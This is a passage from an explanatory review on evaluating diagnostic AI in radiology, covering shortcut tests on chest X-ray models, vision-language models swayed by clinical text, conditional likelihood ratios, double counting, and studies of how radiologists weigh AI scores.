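Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this test on 452 chest X-rays with outlined findings. Of the systems they tested, an image-only classifier had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on patients with and without the finding). Covering the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, and covering an equal area in a comparable part of the chest changed 2.8%. When the finding was an enlarged heart, covering the marked area changed the classifier's answer in just 1% of cases.

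This result is concerning, but it doesn't prove that the classifier ignored signs of disease. Some patients had the finding in several places, and the mask covered only one. Disease can also alter the image outside the outlined area. When the finding was an enlarged heart, the size of the black rectangle covering it may have revealed the heart's size. The classifier did respond to the image as a whole, since 59.5% of its correct answers changed when the researchers substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

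If the score stays high when the finding is covered, that is a reason for further tests. A drop in the score is encouraging only if a mask of the same size elsewhere on the image has little effect, because a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training data and can alter the score wherever it is placed. Neither masking nor cropping removes scanner traces that run through the whole image.

### Models that read the order as well as the image

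Vision-language models take an image and text together and produce text. If a hospital's software sends the order with the X-ray, the model's input may include "84, fall, cannot bear weight, hip fracture?" The finding may then come from the order rather than the X-ray. The radiologist has read the same order, so the finding could be based almost entirely on information the radiologist already has.

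These models are easy to test because the evaluator can change one input and leave the other unchanged. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether 1,000 chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

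| Model | Own image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

In the column for swapped images, "correct" means the answer still matched the original patient's diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 82%, so it usually kept its answer when the X-ray showed the opposite. The image added nothing to its accuracy, although GPT-5 could do better than chance from the image alone.

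These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary order. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text as clinical history in some places and as a radiology report in others. The correct answers came from radiology reports, so a model given the report could read the answer in it.

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) separated the different kinds of text. They asked ten models to label 240 chest X-rays, choosing among 12 labels. For each X-ray, a radiologist rewrote the clinical indication (the short reason for the examination) to suggest a different finding. When a model had answered correctly from the image alone, adding the rewritten indication made its answer wrong in an average of 45.6% of cases. But adding the original indication also did this in 31.3%.

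Without that comparison, an evaluator would have attributed the whole 45.6% to the misleading content. The difference of about 14 percentage points is a better estimate of its effect. Of the wrong answers that followed a rewritten indication, 64.2% named the finding it suggested. A rewritten preliminary report had a much stronger effect. It overturned 78.1% of correct answers, and 85.3% of the resulting errors named the suggested finding.

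From the image alone, the models were right in only 8.3% to 35.8% of cases, and guessing among 12 labels would be right in 8.3%. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, which almost any change to the input could overturn. Each model also gave few correct answers, between 20 and 86.

Accurate clinical text can raise a model's accuracy, which makes the text's overlap with what the radiologist already knows harder to notice. With the original indication, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 37.1%. A developer would see an improvement, but the extra information came from a form the radiologist has already read.

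The reverse test is to keep the text and remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on standard visual tests when they received no image. With no special instructions, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The evaluator should remove the image without telling the model, because GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. A blank or scrambled image is also worth trying. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses both, along with a similar image from another case.

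Swapping images shows more clearly than removing them whether a model uses the image, provided the evaluator makes two swaps. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray once with another patient's X-ray showing the same finding status and once with one showing the opposite status. A model that reads the image should change its answer only in the second case. Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its correct answers when the status was the same and 54% when it was the opposite, so it used the image, though unreliably. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image.

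The model's instructions can also affect the result. Restrepo and colleagues told the models to prioritize the image and saw no meaningful change. In a small trial by Lee and colleagues, however, a prompt about possible conflicts made GPT-5.5 less likely to follow misleading text. A hospital should therefore test the installed product, with its own instructions and model version, instead of relying on published results for the underlying model.

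### A test plan for a hospital that has only the scores

A hospital can do the following with a spreadsheet of past patients and someone who knows basic statistics.

1. **Collect the cases.** Take consecutive patients, including those with no sign of disease. Record the raw score if the tool provides one, the flag, and the software version. Add age, sex, body mass index, pain, recent falls, department, scanner, order priority and waiting time.

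2. **Establish the diagnosis independently.** Use later scans, operations and follow-up records. Don't rely on reports by radiologists who had seen the score, because their agreement with the tool may be its own doing.

3. **Choose the variables and the limits in advance.** Rank the variables by how strongly they go with the disease in the hospital's own records. Write down how large a drop in AUC, or how large a rise in false alarms, would be unacceptable.

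4. **Look at the healthy patients first.** Compare their scores across scanners, departments and levels of priority, among people of similar age. Patients without the disease who had two X-rays on different scanners within a few days are particularly useful, since the scores should be close.

5. **Compare the whole hospital with each scanner.** Calculate the AUC for everyone and then for each scanner separately. At the vendor's threshold, count the missed cases and false alarms in each group.

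6. **Build the matched sets.** Match first on age and sex, then on all patient variables, then on process variables as well. Include a random set of the same size. Aim for about 200 patients with the disease, and treat a result from 50 as a check for gross failure only.

7. **Resubmit some old cases if the tool allows it.** Cover the finding in some images and an equal area elsewhere in others. If the tool reads the order, submit the same image with the original text, with no text, and with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Then keep the text and swap the image.

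8. **Turn the result into a rule for use.** If the tool holds up in the fully matched set, radiologists can treat its score largely as evidence from the image. If its AUC falls to about 0.5, the score adds almost nothing for a radiologist who knows the matched variables. For anything in between, give radiologists the detection and false-alarm rates from the set matched on what they already know, and repeat the tests when the hospital changes its scanners or the vendor updates the software.

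## Combining the score with the reading and the history

Once a hospital has tested what a score depends on, the radiologist still has to turn the score into a probability for one patient, usually after reading the request form and looking at the X-ray. The standard rule for combining evidence still works, but with a different multiplier from the one in the tool's published results.

### Which likelihood ratio to use

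The earlier calculation for the 84-year-old woman used Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds (the chance of a fracture divided by the chance of none) by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Clinicians learn this as a recipe, and Unbound Medicine's *ODDS-LIKELIHOOD RATIOS* also describes a printed chart that does the arithmetic with a straightedge.

The likelihood ratio in this recipe usually comes from a study that pooled all its patients. It compares how often the tool flags people with a fracture and people without one, whatever their age or history. But the radiologist's "odds before" already include the history and the reading, so the comparison should be among patients who have the same history and reading. Writing K for everything the radiologist has already taken into account, the rule becomes:

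odds(fracture, given K and the score) = odds(fracture, given K) × P(score, given fracture and K) ÷ P(score, given no fracture and K)

The last two terms form the conditional likelihood ratio. It equals the published ratio if the score and K are independent both among patients with a fracture and among patients without one. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a doctor who has a patient's temperature and a lab result. Records of how each one separately relates to infection are enough for the best decision only if the two are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the doctor needs records of both measurements from the same patients.

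The tool and the radiologist can be conditionally independent and still agree often, because both respond to fractures. Conditional independence fails when they also tend to suspect the same patients among those whose hips are intact, for example because both are more suspicious of frail patients.

### Three tools with the same published accuracy

Suppose 10,000 patients have a hip X-ray and 300 of them have a fracture. Of those with a fracture, 60% (180 people) had a recent fall, as did 12% of the rest (1,164 people). A patient who fell recently therefore has a 180 in 1,344 chance of a fracture, or 13%, compared with 3% across all 10,000 patients.

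The hospital can choose among three tools. Each flags 60% of patients with a fracture (its sensitivity) and 12% of patients without one (a specificity of 88%), so each has a published likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 12 = 5. The first tool detects only signs of a fall and flags everyone who fell. The second is equally likely to flag patients who fell and patients who didn't, if their fracture status is the same. The third depends partly on the fall, and among patients who fell, it flags 75% of those with a fracture and 40% of those without.

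| Patients who fell | Copies the fall | Independent of the fall | Overlaps in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 180 with a fracture | 180 | 108 | 135 |
| Flagged, of 1,164 without a fracture | 1,164 | 140 | 466 |
| Conditional likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Probability of fracture after a flag | 13% | 44% | 22% |

A radiologist who multiplies by the published ratio gets 44% with all three tools. That is correct for the independent tool, but it is twice the true figure for the overlapping one and more than three times the true figure for the one that copies the fall. The radiologist could not tell the tools apart from their published accuracy.

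A flag from the overlapping tool deserves much less weight when it agrees with the history, but nearly full weight when it disagrees. Among patients who did not fall, the tool must flag 45 of the 120 with a fracture and 698 of the 8,536 without one to reach its overall accuracy. This gives a likelihood ratio of 4.6, close to the published 5. A negative result in someone who did fall also deserves full weight, since it lowers the probability of fracture from 13% to 6%, slightly further than the published figures imply. A single rule such as "trust this tool half as much" would therefore be wrong for many patients.

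The New York hip study allows the same calculation with real patients. The likelihood ratio of a flag was 2.8 on the full test set, about 1.7 against healthy patients matched on all the patient variables, and about 1.2 against those also matched on process variables. A radiologist who knew the patient variables and used 2.8 would have overstated the evidence each time the model flagged someone who resembled a fracture patient.

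The reading matters in the same way as the history. The 84-year-old woman's film looks normal, and the X-rays of Christensen and colleagues' MRI patients had presumably not settled the question either. The ratio of about 3 from those patients is therefore more suitable for her than the overall 7.2, although it is based on small numbers.

### Which information calls for which correction

A radiologist rarely has a conditional likelihood ratio for every combination of facts. If the hospital's tests have shown which variables the score depends on, the radiologist can at least work out the direction of the correction.

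Age, sex, pain and a recent fall are usually on the request form. If the score depends on them, the radiologist should discount it, because these facts are already in the pre-test probability. The discount applies only to facts the radiologist has and uses, and request forms are often poor. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) includes a study by Lacson and colleagues in which four readers compared the reason given on the order with the doctors' own notes. In 135 of 315 examinations, the order was incomplete or inaccurate in a way that could have affected the interpretation. If nobody wrote down that the patient fell, a score that reflects the fall adds information the radiologist didn't have. The same score can therefore deserve more weight at night, with a two-word request, than in a clinic with full notes.

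The radiologist doesn't know the values of other variables. Body mass index may be missing from the form, and few radiologists know how long the patient waited or how often fractures turn up on a particular scanner. A score that depends on these variables contains new information, so discounting it as repetition would be a mistake. But process information, such as which scanner was used, is reliable only while the hospital's routine stays the same. If such a variable is useful, getting it directly from the record is safer for the radiologist, because then someone will notice when the scanner or the routine changes.

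Order priority needs separate treatment because it reflects another clinician's suspicion. Suppose an emergency doctor examines a patient, puts the chance of a fracture at 30% and marks the order urgent. The tool detects signs that the examination was urgent and flags the image. The radiologist sees no break but reports a possible fracture because of the flag. The doctor treats the report as a second opinion and multiplies the odds of a fracture by 5, from 30:70 to 150:70, which raises the probability from 30% to 68%. If the flag reflected only the urgency, the doctor has counted the same suspicion twice, and the probability should still be 30%.

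The radiologist in this example may have done nothing wrong in using the flag. If the request form didn't mention the urgency, the flag gave the radiologist new information, though the doctor already knew it. The radiologist can keep the doctor's suspicion from being counted twice by reporting the film findings separately from the tool's output, so that the doctor doesn't mistake one for the other. Department and waiting time can also reflect a colleague's judgement, since that judgement often decides where a patient goes and how fast.

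Badgeley and colleagues suggest that a multimodal model could make these corrections easier by attributing one part of its prediction to the image and another to the recorded variables. If the model showed how much being past the menopause had raised a woman's predicted risk, a doctor who knew she was taking hormone replacement therapy could adjust that part. The attribution would be incomplete, though, because the image part can still reflect her age.

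### The older question of reading with or without the history

Radiologists faced a version of this problem long before they had software. If a radiologist reads an X-ray after seeing the clinical history, the report partly reflects that history, which the doctor receiving the report also has. Reading the X-ray without the history would keep the report independent of it, but might make the reading worse.

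Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. The information improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any study. The improvement was smaller in the ten studies that used real histories than in the six that used invented but plausible ones. Castillo and colleagues later reviewed 20 studies and also found that clinical information mostly helped, although the studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9.

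Part of this improvement comes from readers looking in the right place. In one of the reviewed studies, by Rickett and colleagues, seven readers interpreted 50 X-rays of injured limbs. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when the request gave the exact site of the symptoms instead of a phrase like "injured hand". In another, by Berbaum and colleagues, nine readers viewed children's X-rays and received the history before, afterwards or not at all. Accuracy was 0.745 with the history first, 0.693 with it afterwards and 0.675 without it, and the last two figures did not differ significantly. If the history had only shifted the pre-test probability, it should have been about as useful after viewing as before, so it seems to have changed what the readers saw.

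A clinical history can also make readings less accurate. Doubilet and Herman gave readers chest X-rays with subtle abnormalities. Readers found 84% of the abnormalities when the history suggested them, compared with 38% when the history was unrelated. But they also reported nine findings that were not there, all suggested by the history. Babcook and colleagues used equivocal chest X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. A suggestive history led readers to report significantly more signs of disease on the X-rays of the healthy children, but made no significant difference for the sick ones. Leslie and colleagues had radiologists reread CT scans with the request form. In three of the five cases where the form contained wrong information, the report became less accurate.

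The expected frequency of disease may have a similar effect. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues used the clinical history to vary this expectation while radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules. Radiologists overcalled more when they expected more disease, although Castillo and colleagues consider the study's conditions too extreme to represent ordinary practice.

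Simple comparisons of accuracy can't distinguish better perception from repetition of the history. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) shows this with women who had breast symptoms and underwent both a mammogram and an ultrasound. The AUC of the ultrasound readings was 4.6% higher when readers could see the mammogram. But whoever treats the woman has both results, so it is fairer to combine the two results and compare their accuracy with and without the ultrasound reader having seen the mammogram. The differences were then much smaller, because most of the apparent gain was information from the mammogram repeated in the ultrasound reading.

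The same method suits diagnostic software. A tool that picks up the patient's age has a higher AUC for the same reason that the ultrasound did, and the useful comparison is history, reading and score together against history and reading alone. A reading made with the history on view already reflects that history, so multiplying a pre-test probability based on the fall by a ratio for that reading may count the fall twice, even before the score is added. It is simpler to form one probability from the history and the film together, and to use that as the "odds before" when the score arrives.

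### When double counting does more harm than good

The simulated clinician in New York double counted and still did better with the score than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this should happen and when a person would do better without the tool.

In their general result, the effect of a tool is the improvement a perfect user would get by adding the score to what the user already knows, minus the loss from using the score imperfectly. If the loss is larger, the tool makes decisions worse, even though it contains real information.

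How much a tool adds to the doctor's reading can be very different from the tool's accuracy on its own. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the doctor and the tool each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the tool make errors independently, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If the tool merely copies the doctor, the probability stays at 6.5% when both flag the patient.

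Amin and colleagues study double counting in a simplified model where the task is to estimate a number, such as the severity of a disease. The evidence is many small clues, some held by the human and some by the tool. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the tool's clues that the human also has, so the score contains only new information for the human at λ = 0 and none at λ = 1. Each source's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a better source has a higher precision.

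The human in the model knows how precise each source is and weights it accordingly, but treats the tool's estimate as independent. Call the precision of the prior knowledge p, that of the human's own information h and that of the tool a, and let T = p + h + a. The expected squared error, or loss, is then:

loss = 1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the loss if the sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Averaging partly cancels errors from separate clues, but an error in a shared clue shifts both estimates in the same direction. For comparison, the human alone has a loss of 1/(p + h), and the tool alone has a loss of 1/(p + a).

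The table gives an example with p = 1, h = 1 and λ = 0.67, so the radiologist already knows two thirds of what the tool uses. The last column shows the loss for someone who knows the overlap and corrects for it perfectly.

| Tool's precision | Radiologist alone | Tool alone | Radiologist who double counts | Radiologist who corrects for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
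| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A weak tool with a precision of 0.5 does slight harm. The radiologist gives it a weight of 20% when the best weight would be about 10%, and counting the shared clues twice reduces accuracy more than the few new clues improve it. A tool as good as the radiologist helps despite the double counting. At a precision of 1.4, the tool does better alone than with a radiologist who double counts.

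Double counting causes a different mistake at 1.4 than at 0.5. It can lead a radiologist to trust a strong tool too little. At 1.4, the tool's score already reflects about 94% of the radiologist's clues, along with many others, so the radiologist's own reading should get a weight of only about 7%. A radiologist who treats the reading and the score as independent gives the reading 29%, and gives the tool 41% instead of 52%.

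Amin and colleagues give exact conditions for each outcome:

- If λ is below one half, even a weak tool improves the decisions of someone who double counts.
- If λ is above one half, the tool helps only when a is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1). With the values in the table, this threshold is 0.68.
- The tool alone beats the human who uses it when 2λa(p + a) is greater than h(p + h + a). Here that happens above a precision of about 1.10.
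- The human with the tool can beat both the human alone and the tool alone only if λ is below ½ + h/(2(p + h)), which is 0.75 here.

They also argue that λ stays roughly the same as a tool improves, as long as it uses the same sources of information. An update that extracts more from the same X-ray would find new clues and shared clues in about the same proportion as before. λ could change if the tool is given a new source, such as earlier scans, or if radiologists change what they look at. They recommend that developers train tools to predict what people miss.

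They conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if tools keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. This conclusion needs more caution, because in their own set-up the tool can reach only part of the available information, and a radiologist may have clues from outside that part, such as a phone call with the doctor who examined the patient. If half of the radiologist's information is out of the tool's reach and λ is still 0.67, the tool's precision can't rise above about 0.75. That is high enough for the tool to help, but below the 1.10 at which it would do better alone.

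The model uses no patient data, and several of its assumptions don't hold in a radiology department. It treats the unknown as a number with a bell-shaped distribution, whereas a hip is either broken or not. Its squared-error measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although missing a hip fracture is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It assumes that the human knows exactly how precise both sources are and ignores their overlap completely, while real radiologists may correct for some of the overlap or pay too little attention to the tool for other reasons. It also assumes that every clue is genuine and permanent, so it doesn't account for shortcuts that stop working in a new hospital. The thresholds therefore can't show whether a particular product is good enough. The warning about weak tools that mostly repeat the request form probably does carry over, as does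 the finding that the radiologist who corrects for the overlap does best in every row of the table.

### Estimating the weight from local patients

A hospital can measure how much weight a score deserves there. For each of a series of patients it needs four things: the radiologist's probability of fracture before seeing the score, the main facts on the request form, the score, and the confirmed outcome. A statistician can then fit a logistic regression to the outcomes:

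log odds of fracture = constant + b × log odds of the radiologist's probability + c × log odds of the score + terms for age, fall and other facts

The coefficient c is the weight of the score once the model has taken the reading and the history into account. If b and c are both close to 1, the score is independent evidence and the radiologist can use it without discounting it. (The constant subtracts the general fracture rate once, because both probabilities include it.) If c is close to 0, the score adds almost nothing to what the radiologist already knows. A value of 0.4 means raising the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.4, which reduces a ratio of 5 to 1.9. A flag from the partly overlapping tool had about that likelihood ratio in a patient who had fallen.

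A low c can also mean that the score is overconfident. Fitting the score alone helps to distinguish overconfidence from overlap. A calibrated score gets a coefficient of about 1 by itself, and if that drops to 0.4 when the model also includes the reading and the history, overlap is the likely reason. If the coefficients for age and falls stay well above zero, the radiologists have been giving those facts too little weight in their own probabilities.

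If a tool returns only a flag, calculating the conditional likelihood ratio for a patient requires two models, one that uses the reading and the clinical facts and one that also uses the flag. The ratio is the odds from the second model divided by the odds from the first. In the invented example, a patient who fell has odds of 180 to 1,164 before the flag from the overlapping tool and 135 to 466 after it, a ratio of 1.9. The same flag had a ratio of 4.6 in patients who had not fallen, so the second model should include an interaction term, which lets the effect of the flag differ between the two groups.

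The quality of the data matters more than the choice of software. Radiologists must write down their own probability of a fracture before they see the score, or the score will influence it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that logistic regression can handle both yes-or-no and continuous results, but that in its usual form it needs the results of every test for every patient. If a hospital ran the tool only on doubtful X-rays, its findings would apply only to doubtful X-rays. The hospital must also know the outcome for patients whom everyone thought healthy. Few of them will have had a second scan, so the hospital has to check whether a fracture was found in the following weeks.

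How the hospital selects patients also affects the probabilities. If it collects 200 patients with a fracture and 200 without, the model will be fitted to a 50% fracture rate and overstate the risk for everyone. *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* describes Albert's 1982 method, which derives likelihood ratios from a logistic regression and corrects for the share of diseased patients in the sample. The correction works if the healthy patients are a random sample. The matched sets from the earlier tests are unsuitable for this model, because matching on falls removes the association between falls and fractures that the model has to estimate.

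With a few hundred patients, the hospital should keep the model small and report the uncertainty around c. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 gives radiologists almost no guidance. The hospital should also check the fitted model on later patients, comparing its calibration and AUC with and without the score. If the score makes no visible difference, the simplest policy is to stop using it for that purpose.

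Few radiologists will want to calculate powers of likelihood ratios during a shift, so the hospital should turn the result into a short table. Each row could combine a reading (normal, doubtful or fracture), one or two important facts and the flag. It would then give the share of such patients who had a fracture. With enough patients, the hospital can calculate these shares by counting and skip the regression.

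### When there are no local data

Most users of a new tool will have none of this, but they can still put limits on what a flag might mean. If the score overlaps with what the radiologist already knows, the conditional likelihood ratio of a flag will usually lie between 1 and the published figure. The radiologist can calculate the probability at both ends and check whether the decision would be the same.

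For the 84-year-old woman, the probability ranges from 27%, if the flag adds nothing, to 73%, if the published ratio of 7.2 applies in full. Her doctors would order a second scan at either end of that range, so they don't need to determine how much new information the score added. For a patient whose probability ranges from 13% to 44%, the decision may depend on the hospital's threshold for scanning. If the two ends lead to different decisions, the radiologist should look for evidence that doesn't rely on the same clues, such as a further X-ray view or an MRI scan, instead of picking a number in the middle, because no study has established a standard discount that would justify one.

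Published studies sometimes narrow the range. The most useful figures come from patients like the one in question, such as those who had a definitive scan after a normal or doubtful film.

Counting how often the tool flags patients without fractures can narrow the estimate further. Fractures are rare and take months to collect, but a busy hospital soon sees 100 people who fell and had no fracture. Suppose the tool flagged 40 of them, although its published specificity of 88% predicts 12. Even if it flags every fracture in patients who fell, the conditional likelihood ratio of a flag can't be more than 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5. A flag would then raise a 13% chance of a fracture after a fall to 28% at most. With only 100 patients, the true limit on the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3.3, but that whole range is well below the published ratio of 5.

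## What radiologists do when they are given a score

Few radiologists have a table of local probabilities, so most have to judge for themselves how much a score should change their opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how they do this. In its experiment, radiologists gave the score too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. Seeing the score did not make them more accurate on average. Other experiments have found that radiologists follow wrong suggestions far too readily. The two findings are compatible, although they seem to contradict each other.

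### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. The cases were 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals who had had a chest X-ray. The scores came from CheXpert, an image-only model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. For each patient, it gave the probability of each of several findings.

The researchers always showed the radiologists the X-ray, and varied whether they added the score, the clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: a clouded area in the lung (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the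 centre of the chest.

A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it, so the researchers used three designs:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the score and then read them again with it.

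Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by closeness to the opinion of five chest specialists. Each specialist had at least ten years of experience and read every case with its history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

### A better tool and no better readings

The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A regression that combined the radiologist's reading with the model's score had an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists.

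The table shows the results when radiologists received the information themselves. The deviation is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the standard, so a radiologist who gives a 20% probability to an absent finding has a deviation of 0.20. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Measure | X-ray only | Effect of the score | Effect of the history | Additional effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
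| Deviation from the standard | 0.226 | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) | +0.001 (0.005) |
| Distance from the model's score | 0.212 | −0.040 (0.003) | −0.001 (0.002) | +0.002 (0.003) |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +5.9 (2.3) | +8.1 (2.5) | −1.2 (3.5) |

The history reduced the deviation by 4.0%. The score had no significant effect on the deviation, although radiologists clearly took the score into account, since their probabilities moved closer to it. The score also slowed them down slightly.

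Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the score brought radiologists closer to the standard when it was below 20%, but made them less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The score also helped radiologists who had been unsure and made those who had been confident that a finding was absent less accurate. This last pattern is less convincing than the others, because a radiologist who gave a probability near zero the first time can hardly go lower the second time, with or without the score. Grouping the cases by score avoids this problem.

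The model's rank among the radiologists depends heavily on the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues built the standard from the participants' own readings instead of the specialists', the model did better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The finding that the score had no substantial benefit is more robust. Across six alternative analyses, the score's effect on the deviation ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019.

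### Two weights and a wrong likelihood ratio

To find out why a good score did so little, the researchers compared each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without it. They described the change with this equation:

log odds with the score = b × log likelihood ratio of the score + d × log odds without the score

The weight b measures how strongly the radiologist responds to the score, and the weight d measures how strongly they keep to their own reading. Bayes' rule requires both weights to be 1 and the likelihood ratio to be conditional, meaning that it is calculated among patients with the same reading. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger.

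A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses the ratio for all patients instead of the conditional one. The researchers therefore fitted the equation under different assumptions about which ratio radiologists use. The last column shows how badly each version fits the data.

| Assumption about the radiologist | b | d | Misfit (J-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the score as independent evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
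| Allows for overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for overlap, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fits best by a wide margin. According to its estimates, radiologists double counted and also gave the score about 30% of the weight they gave their own reading. A b of 0.26 reduces a likelihood ratio of 5 to about 1.5. A d of 0.88 pulls the radiologist's own opinion towards 50%, so 5% becomes about 7% before the score has any effect.

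The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Participants' probabilities were not well calibrated, and when the researchers corrected for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The two weights were then almost equal, but the model with double counting still fitted much better than the other two, although none of the three fitted well in absolute terms. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. They also compared complete disregard of the overlap with full allowance for it, so radiologists may correct for a small part of it.

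In a November 2025 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the correct probabilities with a different machine-learning method and reached the same main conclusions. That version is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which states that its working papers have not been peer-reviewed.

### Why underweighting is safe and double counting is not

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 28% and recommends follow-up above 33%. The participants' decisions implied about this threshold, because they treated a false alarm as roughly half as bad as a miss. The tool then gives a positive result with a published likelihood ratio of 5. A radiologist with a b of 0.26 and a d of 1 moves from 28% to 37% and recommends follow-up.

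If the tool's evidence is entirely new, the correct probability is 66%, so the radiologist has moved much too little but still made the right decision. More generally, when d is 1 and the radiologist uses the conditional ratio, underweighting the score can't lead to a worse decision than the radiologist would have made alone. An underweighted score moves the radiologist only part of the way from the original opinion to the correct one, so if the radiologist crosses the threshold, the correct probability is also past it. The radiologist may still miss some of the score's benefit.

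If the tool only repeats what the radiologist has already seen, the correct probability is still 28%. Giving the score little weight makes the error smaller, but the radiologist again ends up at 37% and recommends follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

A radiologist who double counts can even adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of all patients have a finding, the radiologist estimates a 60% chance for this patient from the X-ray, and the tool gives 30%. That score should lower the radiologist's estimate, because patients whose X-rays look this suspicious usually get higher scores. A radiologist who double counts may raise it instead, because 30% is above the 15% average.

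Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the ratio for all patients compared with the conditional ratio. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Ratio for all patients, compared with the conditional ratio | Share of readings | Change in deviation with the score | Change for a perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, equal or weaker | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Same direction, stronger | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
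| Opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists did better only in the first group, where ignoring the overlap would not make them overreact. Double counting predicts this pattern, whereas underweighting alone would have produced improvements in all three groups. The fitted equation explains the direction of the changes better than their size. In the first group, it predicts an improvement of 0.018, but the observed improvement was 0.095. Some of the difference may come from ordinary variation between two readings by the same person, since the researchers used the first reading to sort the cases.

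The model's calibration may also have contributed to the harm. Participants learned from the instructions that a score of 80% meant 80 cases in 100. But the scores in the first design averaged about 31%, while the two main findings were present in only about 15% of cases according to the standard. If that average refers to the same two findings, a middling score overstated the risk, and a radiologist who took it literally would have become too suspicious even if they understood the overlap perfectly. The researchers leave open whether participants reasoned badly or misunderstood the scores.

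### What the experiment did not vary

At least part of the overlap in this experiment came from the X-ray, which was available to both the model and the radiologist. The researchers did not vary how much the model relied on patient or process variables, so the results can't show whether radiologists would notice such reliance or correct for it. A later experiment with deliberately biased models addresses that question more directly.

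Participants also received unusually clear information about the tool's inputs. They read repeatedly in the instructions that the model used only the X-ray and not the clinical history, and they had to answer a question about this correctly before they could start. This description of the inputs was accurate, so a careful participant could reasonably have concluded that the score and the history were separate evidence. The experiment did not test whether the score reflected any of the history through the pixels.

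The table of average effects seems relevant to whether the score repeated much of the history, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it did. If the two had overlapped, the history should have helped less when radiologists also had the score. The history itself changed the deviation by only −0.009, and the additional effect of having both was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.009 to +0.011. The data are therefore compatible with the score doubling the benefit of the history or removing it completely.

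Even a precise zero would be hard to interpret, because some radiologists may have counted a fact twice while others used the history to reject a wrong score, and these effects would cancel in the average. The distance from the score is slightly more informative. If the score had strongly reflected the history, radiologists who saw only the history should have moved closer to the score without seeing it. They moved by only 0.001. This is weak evidence against a large overlap between the history and CheXpert's scores, and we can infer little from it about a hip model whose scores depend on falls and order priority.

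CheXpert is also an old model. Newer tools may make fewer errors, or the errors they have in common with radiologists may be different. The patients had no earlier X-rays for comparison, and the participants had little time to get to know the tool.

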